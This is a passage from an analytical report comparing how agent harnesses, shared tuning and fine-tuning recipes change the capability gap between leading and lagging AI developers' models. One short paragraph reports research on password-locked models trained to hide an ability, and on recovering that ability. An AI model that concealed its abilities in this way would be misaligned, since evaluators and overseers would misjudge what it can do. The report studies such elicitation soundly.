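A harness can also fail to help a follower because it never worked well. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERSE* that many of these programs search for improvements and report their results on the same tasks. They reran AHE and three similar programs with separate tasks for tuning, choosing the best version and final testing. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B did the tasks.

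This model solved 34.0% of the test tasks, which were bug reports from Python projects, in both the bare harness and the harness that AHE produced. Of the other three programs, Self-Harness lowered the score to 29.6%, HarnessX failed to find a version that beat the bare harness at the selection stage, and only Meta-Harness helped, raising the score to 39.2%. When Wang and colleagues tried newer tasks in five programming languages, Meta-Harness's gain mostly disappeared, and all four programs ended up within two points of the bare harness.

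Zhang and colleagues also found that AHE's harnesses help much less on unfamiliar tasks. AHE raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on the 50 tasks they used for tuning and by about three on the other 450. Two independent groups have now seen this drop, and neither result came from changing the model. A follower whose customers bring it unfamiliar work would notice this loss before any problem from moving a harness between models.

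The logs from the VERSE experiments help explain why so many edits don't help. When Wang and colleagues planted a fault in a record, a model that read the record identified the faulty step, or one next to it, only 57% of the time. Over 18 runs, just one in ten of the tasks that an edit was supposed to fix passed in the next round. The edits fixed 148 of the tasks reserved for choosing a version and broke 134 others. About half of the changes in outcome vanished when the researchers ran the task again, so a program can easily keep an edit that only appeared to help by chance, and then build on it.

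These reruns may understate how well AHE works. Wang and colleagues ran each program only once, and they used a fairly small model as the editor, where Lin and colleagues had used GPT-5.4. In some rounds AHE produced no edit that would run. The smaller model's predictions came true a tenth of the time, compared with a third for GPT-5.4. The tasks also differed, but automatic tuning seems to need a capable editor.

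Tuning can produce a general harness when the editor can check its work. Wang and colleagues' program, VERSE, lets the editor try a draft on a few tasks before submitting it, and counts a task as fixed only after the model passes it twice. The editor can also rewrite its own tools and instructions between rounds. The best resulting harness solved 42.3% of the Python tasks. On the newer tasks it solved 37.7%, ten points more than the bare harness, although most of these tasks were in languages VERSE had not seen during tuning.

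### General parts and model-specific parts

Some parts of a harness give a model information or abilities that it can't get by trying harder. Zhang and colleagues list several: a component that runs the smallest relevant test and reports the result, one that detects a missing software package and installs it, and one that checks whether an edit to a file took effect. These are the general parts of a harness, since any model that works on code can use them, just as any model can use a Python interpreter to solve the Tower of Hanoi.

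Other parts of a harness compensate for one model's habits. If a model tends to stop early, its engineers add a reminder to keep going. A model that never stopped early gains nothing from the reminder and may waste time on it. AHE's step and time limits likewise suited the pace of GPT-5.4 at one setting. Lin and colleagues themselves accept that the best harness differs from model to model.

The experiments support this division, but mostly indirectly. Park and colleagues sorted their program's edits into changes to working code and changes to wording, such as prompts and reminders. Both kinds fixed a little over half of the failures they were meant to address, but the wording changes broke 17% of the tasks the model had been passing, compared with 8% for the code changes. One version of the program added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the model to use it whenever it tried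 to send an ordinary message. The share of previously solved tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%.

When the program could choose freely, more than nine times out of ten it made changes to wording, which are easier to write than changes to code. Park and colleagues had to make it concentrate on code during the first part of the search. The harness scored five points higher on new tasks with this and their other restrictions on editing than without them.

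Whether part of a harness transfers seems to depend on more than whether it is code or text. The most useful single component in AHE's harness was its notes, which are text. They held twelve fairly concrete lessons about such things as how to package source code, whereas the system prompt, which did harm, consisted of general exhortation. These tests did not settle which parts transfer between models, because Lin and colleagues tested the components separately only on GPT-5.4, and Park and colleagues counted fixes and breakages only on Opus. A part that does little damage to other *tasks* is probably also safer on other *models*, but that is an inference.

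At one stage of tuning, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 report where the harness had hindered it and what else would have helped. Edits based on these reports raised its score on the 50 tuning tasks from 62% to 66%, but its score on the other 450 fell from 58.4% to 55.8%. They recovered the loss by tuning code and guidance separately and then merging only the edits that didn't conflict. If a model's reports can mislead the tuning of its own harness, they are a poor guide to what another developer's model needs.

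Zhang and colleagues' rule against memorising excludes edits that refer to particular tasks, but it would allow a reminder that suits only GPT-5.4, as long as the reminder named no task. A pool could filter out such edits by trying each one on several members' models and keeping only those that help more than one. All four groups in the table tuned on a single model, so their results may understate how well a harness would transfer if its makers designed it to be portable.

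Knowing how to improve a harness may transfer between models better than the harness itself. Wang and colleagues had their editor tune harnesses for five models and let it build anything for its own use along the way. It built 51 items and tended to build the same things for each model: tools for tracing failures, checks on draft edits, a log of which fixes had lasted, and rules for managing its own time.

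### What a follower would get from a pool

How much this changes the follower's position depends on whether the leader was already using the harness. The AutoSaddler figures can be converted to the logistic ability scale, with Opus as the leader's model and Haiku as the follower's. If the leader is already using the harness and then shares it, the difference in ability shrinks from 1.34 units to 1.08, or by about a fifth. If neither had the harness and they develop it together on the leader's model, the difference grows from 0.97 units to 1.08, because the harness fits the leader's model better. The follower passes more tasks in both cases. These are rough figures from one pair of models, but they show why it matters whose model a pool tunes on, and why a follower would do well to insist on its own.

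A shared harness might also cost the follower more to run than it costs the leader. In the test by Huang and colleagues, their harness fed GPT-5.3-Codex 14.2 million tokens (words or fragments of words) over the 18 tasks, while the Codex harness fed it 8.2 million. Their harness still cost less, at $6.89 against $10.28, because most of that text was repeated and OpenAI charges less for text that its servers have recently stored. A follower that couldn't store and reuse text efficiently would lose much of that saving.

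The follower doesn't have to use the harness unchanged. Park and colleagues put the cost of generating each edit at $14.56, so fifty edits, roughly the length of their GAIA2 search, would cost about $730, plus the cost of running the tasks. That is trivial for a company that trains its own models. The follower could take the general parts from the pool, remove the reminders and time limits that suit another model, and tune the rest overnight. The gains from an unchanged harness are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a competent follower would gain.

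That assumes the follower has good test tasks and a model that can do the editing. AHE's weak results in the VERSE reruns suggest that a small model may not be able to. In that case, a leader's most valuable contribution might be to have its own model improve the follower's harness.

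## Whether weaker models gain more from a harness than the strongest

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), at Salesforce and the University of Illinois, had strong models build harnesses for weaker ones. They used four tests of reasoning about other minds. A typical question describes a change in the world and asks what a character will do next, which depends on whether the character saw the change. Harder questions ask what one person thinks another believes, or what someone's movements suggest they are looking for.

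The builder, a model such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, received 195 sample questions with their answers, or 5% of the 3,900 in the four tests. It could write any software around the weaker model, test it on the samples and revise it, but it could not retrain the weaker model or see the remaining questions. Qian and colleagues ran this experiment 72 times with eight builder models, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort.

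In 57 of the runs, the weaker model was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. It averaged 49% across the four tests without a harness, 76% with one and 91% with the best one. Every harness helped it. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a harness, so most of the harnesses improved the small model's results more than switching to the full-size model would have.

### How much headroom explains

Five of the builders also made harnesses for Gemini-3.5-flash, a stronger model that scored 76% unaided. Their harnesses raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by an average of 26 percentage points and Gemini's by 11. Measuring in percentage points explains only part of that difference, because the harnesses also multiplied GPT-5.4-mini's odds of a right answer by more, about 3.1 compared with 2.1 for Gemini. This closed about a third of the gap between the two models on the logistic ability scale.

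The averages hide large differences between the tests:

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini alone | In a harness | Gemini-3.5-flash alone | In a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 89% | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 71% | 98% | 96% |

On BigToM, which asks about characters who did or didn't see a change, the two models started at the same level and each gained about 40 points. Gemini gained far less on MMToM-QA, where it started well ahead, and its scores fell on the other two tests. Its smaller average gain therefore depends heavily on which tests Qian and colleagues chose. On four tests like BigToM, it would probably have gained as much as the weaker model.

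Qian and colleagues describe this pattern as a "headroom law", by which a harness raises a model's score more on tests where the model gets more questions wrong. Headroom and gain had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities are calculated from the starting score, and a low starting score tends to raise both. If scores with the harness were unrelated to starting scores and equally spread out, the correlation would still be about 0.71.

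Some of GPT-5.4-mini's headroom was also unusually easy to fill. MMToM-QA's questions offer two answers, so random guessing would score 50%, yet the model scored 41%. One likely reason is that it gave some answers in a form the marking program couldn't read. All 57 harnesses forced it to answer in the right form. A developer selling the model would probably have fixed such a basic problem already, and so would gain less from a shared harness than these figures suggest.

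### When code answers for the model

Much of the improvement came from using code or fixed rules, instead of the weaker model, to answer questions. BigToM's questions were generated from templates, so a program can often detect whether the character saw the change and pick the matching answer. In the runs where Qian and colleagues could trace each answer, code or fixed rules handled about 94% of BigToM, half of Hi-ToM and just over a third of MuMA-ToM. Harnesses that answered more questions this way tended to score higher.

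In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a harness whose code answered every question and scored 88%. GPT-5.4-mini contributed nothing to that result, so any other model would have got the same score in its place. The best run scored 91% and left about 14% of the questions to the model.

A harness like this will always seem to help the weakest model most, because every model finishes with the same score and the one that started lowest gains the most. A safety tester learns almost nothing from it about what the model can do. The harness could still be useful to a lagging developer whose customers send in work as regular as BigToM's questions, such as standard forms, but it would be much less useful to one whose customers ask for something different every time.

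A follower might not need a leader's help to get some of this benefit. When GPT-5.4-mini built its own harness, it gained 17 to 22 points, depending on the programming environment. That is more than half of the 27 to 31 points that other builders' harnesses added on average in the same environments.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the best builders. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 87.5% with GPT-5.5's harnesses, compared with 68% with harnesses it built itself. With Opus's harnesses, it scored 71% when Opus built them at low reasoning effort and 86% at the highest. Harnesses from Grok-0.1, the weakest builder, added only 7.5 points. A lagging developer therefore couldn't easily find a substitute for a leader's best model as a builder.

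### What a harness breaks

Each of the five builders made Gemini worse on at least one test. Gemini got worse in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test, while GPT-5.4-mini got worse in none of its 20. A strong model already gets most questions right, and an extra rule or instruction can make some of those answers wrong.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, worked out how much of this damage a strong model can tolerate. Let *p* be the share of tasks a model passes in its existing harness, *r* the share of its failures that a new harness rescues, and *q* the share of its successes that the new harness loses. The model will then pass the successes it keeps, *p*(1 − *q*), plus the failures that the harness rescues, (1 − *p*)*r*. Subtracting the original *p* leaves

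net gain = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*.

This is positive only if

*q* < *r*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

Suppose the new harness turns 40% of failures into successes. A follower that passes 50 tasks out of 100 gains 20, so its score rises if it loses fewer than 20 of its 50 successes, which means *q*, the share of successes lost, must be below 0.4. A leader that passes 90 gains four, so it must lose fewer than four of its 90 successes, which means *q* must be below about 0.044.

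In Qian and colleagues' results, for example, the eight strongest harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini corrected an average of 83% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7% of its right ones. At a starting accuracy *p* of 0.49, those rates produce a gain of 39 points. A model that started at 98%, as Gemini did on MuMA-ToM, would lose five points at the same rates. Gemini's own harnesses did less damage, and it lost about two points.

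The formula is an accounting identity that holds for any change to any model. It implies a larger gain for followers if *r* and *q* are the same for weak and strong models, but they may differ. A strong model may be better at ignoring bad advice, which would lower its *q*. Its remaining failures may be the hardest to rescue, which would lower its *r*. Or it may be the only model that can use a hint, which would make its *r* higher than a follower's.

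A lack of headroom limits what a leader can gain from a pool, but the leader doesn't have to accept a loss, since it can switch the harness off wherever testing shows that it does harm. Running Gemini with the harnesses only on the two tests where they helped would have raised its average gain from 11 points to nearly 13.

### Harnesses designed to do little damage

Xia and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, designed their program to keep *q* low. It runs a model three times on each of 100 programming tasks and looks for tasks that the model passed on some attempts and failed on others. An AI agent compares a success with a failure, then writes a piece of advice and a trigger that determines when the harness gives it. A separate reviewer checks both the advice and the trigger.

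One draft instruction was to run the existing tests before finishing and fix any failures. This could have led the model to repair faults unrelated to its task, so the reviewer limited the repairs to failures caused by the model's own changes. The program also checks each trigger against records of other tasks. It rejects advice that would appear in nearly every run, or more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

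Xia and colleagues compared their program with three others on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. The model they used, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed 73.2% of the tasks in a simple harness. The four programs' harnesses rescued similar numbers of failures but lost different numbers of successes. TransHarness rescued 48% of failures and lost 13% of successes, within the formula's limit of 18%, and raised the score by 3.2 points. Meta-Harness, one of the older programs, rescued 47% of failures but lost 23% of successes, and the score fell by 4.1 points. As in the VERSE experiments, some of these rescues and losses are due to luck.

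The timing and wording of the advice affected the score. Giving the same advice at the first opportunity, instead of waiting for the trigger, lowered DeepSeek's score from 76.4% to 72.6%. When the harness prescribed a particular correction instead of telling the model what to check, the score fell to 65.5%, well below where it had started. A pool would have to take similar care with timing and wording for its harnesses to suit leaders as well as followers.

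The program also needed many examples. Harnesses built from 25 or 50 of the 100 tasks made DeepSeek perform worse, and only those built from 75 or more improved it. Members of a pool could help each other just by sharing tasks and records of attempts.

Xia and colleagues then applied the program to three models, each in a simple harness and in the one its developer makes. They used each model's own attempts to tune its harness, so these results show whether the gains carry over to new tasks, not to new models. They tested on DeepSWE and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an updated version of the command-line test that Lin and colleagues used:

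| Model | Starting harness | DeepSWE before | After | Terminal-Bench before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Simple | 65.5% | 69.0% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Developer's own | 55.8% | 63.7% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Simple | 63.4% | 67.3% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Developer's own | 60.2% | 61.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Simple | 73.2% | 76.4% | 84.3% | 86.5% |
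| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Developer's own | 70.8% | 75.2% | 89.9% | 95.5% |

All twelve scores rose, but the gains are small and uncertain. Xia and colleagues give confidence intervals only for DeepSeek, and those intervals include zero for both complete tests in both harnesses.

The gains also depended only loosely on how much room a model had to improve. Qwen, in its developer's harness on DeepSWE, had the most room and gained the most, 7.9 points. But DeepSeek, in its developer's harness on Terminal-Bench, had the least room and made the second-largest gain, 5.6 points, which eliminated more than half of its remaining failures.

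### DeepSeek's win over GPT-6 Astra

That last result put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ahead of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, which scored 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It doesn't show that a good harness can lift a follower past a leader, because Astra ran in a plain harness, Terminus 2, and at less than its highest reasoning setting. Xia and colleagues took Astra's score from a public leaderboard, whose operator had run the model that way. In Terminus 2, DeepSeek scored 84.3%, and 86.5% after TransHarness had improved the harness, so Astra was still ahead.

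DeepSeek's own harness had brought its model level with Astra before TransHarness changed anything. A lagging developer's model in a good harness can evidently match a leading developer's model in a plain one, but leading developers have good harnesses too.

The comparison also doesn't show whether Astra would gain more or less than DeepSeek from the same treatment, because Xia and colleagues did not build a harness for Astra. Astra scored 89.9%, which left it exactly as much room to improve as DeepSeek had in its own harness, and DeepSeek gained 5.6 points from there, or five tasks out of 89.

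### Stronger models on harder questions

Before collecting any data, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which may have to search the web, read files and combine several steps. Starace, an independent researcher, used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, and gave each of five models three attempts at every question in each of three harnesses:

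- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- In the planner-actor-rater harness, the model plays three roles in turn: it plans the work, carries it out and judges the result.
- In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a complete plan and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

On the easier questions, Anthropic's models behaved as Starace had predicted. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model was the most sensitive of the three. These are the scores on the harder questions, leaving out attempts that a fault in Anthropic's service had cut short:

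| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Moving from ReAct to the planner-actor-rater harness multiplied the odds of success by 2.2 for Haiku, 2.7 for Sonnet and 4.1 for Opus. The stronger Anthropic models therefore gained more, even after allowing for the shape of the curve. The planner-then-executor harness raised Opus's score by 27 points but lowered Haiku's by 7, so a follower that copied a harness because it worked for a leader could end up with a worse product.

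The pattern doesn't hold for the other developers. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models compared and the least sensitive to its harness on the harder questions, with a gap of six points.

Two other details weaken the case that leaders gain more. The ReAct harness had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so some of Opus's gain may have come from the tools instead of the planning. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, which makes them a cleaner comparison, and the weaker model was much more sensitive to the choice between them. Haiku's scores differed by 26 points, compared with about one point for Opus.

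The faults in Anthropic's service also matter, because they mostly affected the two planning harnesses. Counting these faults as failures reduces Opus's gap on the harder questions to 14 points and makes Haiku's, at 20, the largest of any model. Starace also left extended reasoning off, as Zhang and colleagues had. The results give good reason to doubt that stronger models always depend less on their harness, but they don't establish that they depend on it more.

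Differences between tests may matter just as much. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses. For each of nine tests, they estimated how consistently two harnesses would rank the same models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 for a test of web browsing to 0.85 for a test of scientific programming. These estimates are rough because each test used only two or three harnesses.

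If a harness raised every model's ability by the same amount, the models' ranking would never change. A low figure means that some models suit a particular harness much better than others. A lagging developer might therefore gain a lot or fall further behind on the web-browsing test for reasons that have little to do with already being behind.

### A leader with plenty of headroom

A leading developer's model made the largest recent gain from a change of harness. ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on unfamiliar games whose rules it must work out as it plays. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the test's standard harness and 99.9% in another. The second run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

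According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the two harnesses differ in what the model can retain. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

Astra gained more from the Provider Adapter than from extra reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points higher than its score in the standard harness at maximum effort.

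OpenAI had already tried the same approach on an earlier, weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations. Overall, the two settings tripled OpenAI's scores on the benchmark (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

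TNW reports that Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness. If Sol's score tripled from about that level, it rose by about 16 percentage points while Astra's rose by 37, and Astra, the stronger model, also gained more in odds. This comparison is only approximate because OpenAI and ARC Prize measured separately, and both models come from the same developer.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% directly with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits it did. This exaggerates the difference between the models, as DeepSeek's win over Astra does, because one model had a much better harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

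A pool could share the idea behind the Provider Adapter more easily than the software itself. The adapter handles stored reasoning that outsiders can't read, so another developer would have to build the same functions into its own service. OpenAI already had both settings, so only the other developers would gain.

### Why the weaker model fails

These results are easier to reconcile if you separate headroom, the most a harness could add, from *r*, the share of failures it turns into successes. A weaker model nearly always has more headroom, but *r* depends on why the model fails.

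Some failures have little to do with a lack of ability, such as when a model gives its answer in the wrong form, loses track of a long list or misses an instruction. Other failures involve routine steps that code can do instead. A harness can fix a large share of both kinds for almost any model, so the model with the most of them gains the most. This is consistent with GPT-5.4-mini's large gains and, more loosely, with AHE's larger gains on models weaker than GPT-5.4.

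Other failures happen because the model can't do the work even with good tools and clear instructions. A harness fixes almost none of these failures for a follower, while a leader's model that can nearly do the task may need only a little help. In the earlier logistic-curve example, the shared technique fixed about 8% of the leader's failures on the harder test and 1% of the follower's.

The strongest harnesses that Qian and colleagues tested ran into the same limit. On Hi-ToM, GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered nearly all the questions about facts alone, but only 70% of those that required it to follow four layers of belief about belief.

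Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harness makes every model fail 2% of the tasks it would otherwise pass. On a routine test, it also lets each model pass half of the tasks it would otherwise fail. A weaker model that passes 60% of the tasks without the harness then gains about 19 points, while the strongest model, which passes 95%, gains less than one.

Suppose the follower's model passes 5% of a hard test and the leader's passes 40%. If the harness turns 2% of the follower's failures and 30% of the leader's into passes, the leader gains 18 points and the follower about two, even though the follower has much more room to improve.

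As a follower's models improve, tasks that used to be too hard for them come within reach, and a harness that had been useless on those tasks may start to help. A shared harness could therefore widen the gap on a hard task at first and narrow it a year or two later, even if the harness doesn't change.

A pool set up for safety testing would probably concentrate on tasks at the edge of what the best models can do, because that is where testers are least sure whether a model is dangerous. A leader is likely to gain more than a follower on those tasks. But the pool's members could also use the harnesses in their products, where much of the work is routine and a follower has more to gain. So a follower's model could become noticeably more useful to customers while still failing most of the dangerous tasks the pool was set up to test.

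## Fine-tuning that brings out reasoning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the abilities it brings out remain even without a harness. It can also bring out abilities that prompts miss. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, and prompts with a few solved examples worked moderately well.

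Members of a pool could share a fine-tuning recipe, such as a set of training examples or a method of rewarding good answers, and each apply it to its own model. Each member's gain then depends on what its model can almost do already.

### Revealing an ability or teaching a new one

A model that fails nearly every question on a test may lack the ability completely, or it may have most of the ability and not use it. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues at Berkeley and Anthropic (2026) point out that both kinds of model can start from the same score and improve with training. They propose to tell the two apart by how much information each model has to absorb from training.

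They go through the training examples in order and record the probability *p* that the model gives to the right answer just before it trains on it. An answer that the model thought unlikely supplies a lot of information, measured as −log₂ *p* bits. They add up these bits for all *n* examples, then subtract the bits that *n* new examples would still supply to the finished model:

excess description length = total bits during training − *n* × average bits per new example afterwards.

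Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 training questions with four possible answers each. A model that guesses needs two bits per answer, and training brings this down to 0.2. If one model guesses on the first ten questions and then needs 0.2 bits for each later answer, it has absorbed 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. If another model's bits per answer fall steadily over all 1,000 questions, they average 1.1, and the model has absorbed 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits. Both models finish with the same accuracy, but the first probably had the ability already, while the second had to learn it.

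*Bits That Count* applies this measure to models of several sizes and families. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough. But some quick improvements come only from learning the answer format.

### How little training is enough

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes out before its answer. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered a substantial part of R1-style reasoning performance, but the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

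The small models became better at predicting the text of traces they hadn't trained on, so they had learned what R1's reasoning looks like. But they didn't become much better at solving problems.

A larger model also has more parameters to adjust, which might have explained its advantage. To test this, the researchers used rank-1 LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 parameters, the addition is one column and one row, so training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially with 0.03% as many trainable parameters.

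Small additions of this kind don't work as well on small models. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on a single graphics processor for less than a day. Rank-8 additions, which are eight times the size of rank-1 additions, consistently failed to bring out reasoning. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because this one used rewards instead of traces.

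*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) further reduces the number of trained parameters. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score after pretraining and its score after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of this gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across models of different sizes and families, including reasoning models.

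This can be consistent with the finding that only the large Qwen model benefited, because closing the same percentage of a gap adds more points when the gap is wider. If full fine-tuning would raise a large model's score on some test from 40% to 80%, but a small model's only from 20% to 26%, closing half the gap would add 20 points for the large model and three for the small one. Tuning a handful of parameters may be enough to bring out whatever reasoning ability a model has, but a small model may not have much of it.

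### What random rewards bring out

Developers often train reasoning with rewards instead of traces. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model that scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, before this training.

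| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since each reward was a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach a model any mathematics, so they must have brought out something that was already there in the Qwen models. In Llama and OLMo, two other families of open-weight models, scores mostly stayed flat or fell with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers. Within the Qwen family, smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards.

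Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code in its solutions, even though it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. About 65% of its solutions contained code, and training with random rewards raised that share to over 90%.

Writing code more often can explain only part of the 21-point gain. If solutions with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code to 90% would have lifted the score by eight points, to about 57.6%. Even writing code every time would have added fewer than twelve points.

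Prompting alone could have produced as large a gain. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same problems from 51.0% to 75.4%, a larger gain than random rewards produced. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claimed gains in reasoning should at least exceed improvements like this, which require no training. A lagging developer that had never tried a good prompt would therefore overestimate how much a shared training recipe had helped.

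Others suspect that the model was remembering answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination of Qwen's training data, which already contained the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, fit this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. If a follower's model only got better at recalling old test answers, the follower could advertise a higher score without having a better product.

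*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, a newer model, but not in Llama or OLMo. However, it classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include any question the model had actually learned to solve.

The difference between model families isn't absolute either. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama also gained from uninformative rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle it was already good at, and it almost never wrote code before or after training. The gains seem to depend on how well a model's existing abilities match the task, and Qwen2.5-Math's abilities matched competition mathematics very well.

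### Equal scores, unequal gains

Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) studied one model at different stages of its training, so the versions they compared didn't differ in size or design. They tested saved copies of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, on newly generated arithmetic word problems that couldn't have leaked into its training data.

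Two of these copies each scored 3.5%. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. Since they started at the same score, the shape of the scoring curve can't explain the difference. Anyone who compared two developers' untuned models by their scores could completely miss a difference like this.

The copies went through three stages:

| Stage of OLMo-2's training | Starting score | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
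|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | Near zero | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Soon after the start of mid-training | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 points |

Mid-training follows pretraining and uses smaller amounts of carefully chosen text. Random rewards had erratic effects in this phase. Across twelve copies of the model saved during mid-training, the average change in score ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and four of the eight runs behind that highest average produced most of the gain. Rewarding correct answers already produced reliable gains by the end of pretraining, when the model could answer only one question in forty unaided. A lagging developer whose model scores low may therefore have a much better base model than the score suggests.

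Mao and colleagues also trained the copies from the end of pretraining and the start of mid-training on the same answers with the same random rewards, much as a pool might send one training set to two members. When the later copy had written the answers, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later copy gained 13.7.

The odds for both copies slightly more than doubled, though, so the average gain in ability was about the same. The best of the sixteen runs differed more, reaching 14% for the earlier copy and 57% for the later one. With answers written by the earlier copy, the best runs reached 9.5% and 80% respectively. These differences could matter in practice because a developer can repeat its training and keep the best result, although picking the best of sixteen also favors lucky runs.

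This experiment bears on why random rewards work. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to the training algorithm's limit on each update, which tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and suggests that more accurate models produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. But the two OLMo copies trained on the same wrong answers and still responded differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards and related problems, treats the question as open.

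### Why weak students learn less from strong teachers

Training on another model's traces is a form of distillation, with the other model as the teacher. Several studies have found that small models sometimes learn more from a weaker teacher than from a stronger one. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated one of these studies with Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On five mathematics tests, most students did worse after distillation than before it. Earlier researchers had missed this because they compared distilled students only with one another. The students had already learned to reason fairly well in their original training, and copying the teacher may have overwritten some of that ability.

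Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose fifteen reasoning tasks on which the teachers far outperformed the students. With teachers of 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, distillation consistently helped on eleven of them. On eight of those eleven, the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher, and this advantage shrank or reversed with larger students, which suggests a capacity gap.

A second comparison used two teachers of the same size, one that wrote short traces and one that wrote long ones. Only two of the ten tasks on which distillation worked showed a capacity gap. Where one teacher was much better at a task, its students did at least as well as the other's. A weak student may gain less than a strong one from an excellent teacher, but that doesn't mean a mediocre teacher would be better for it.

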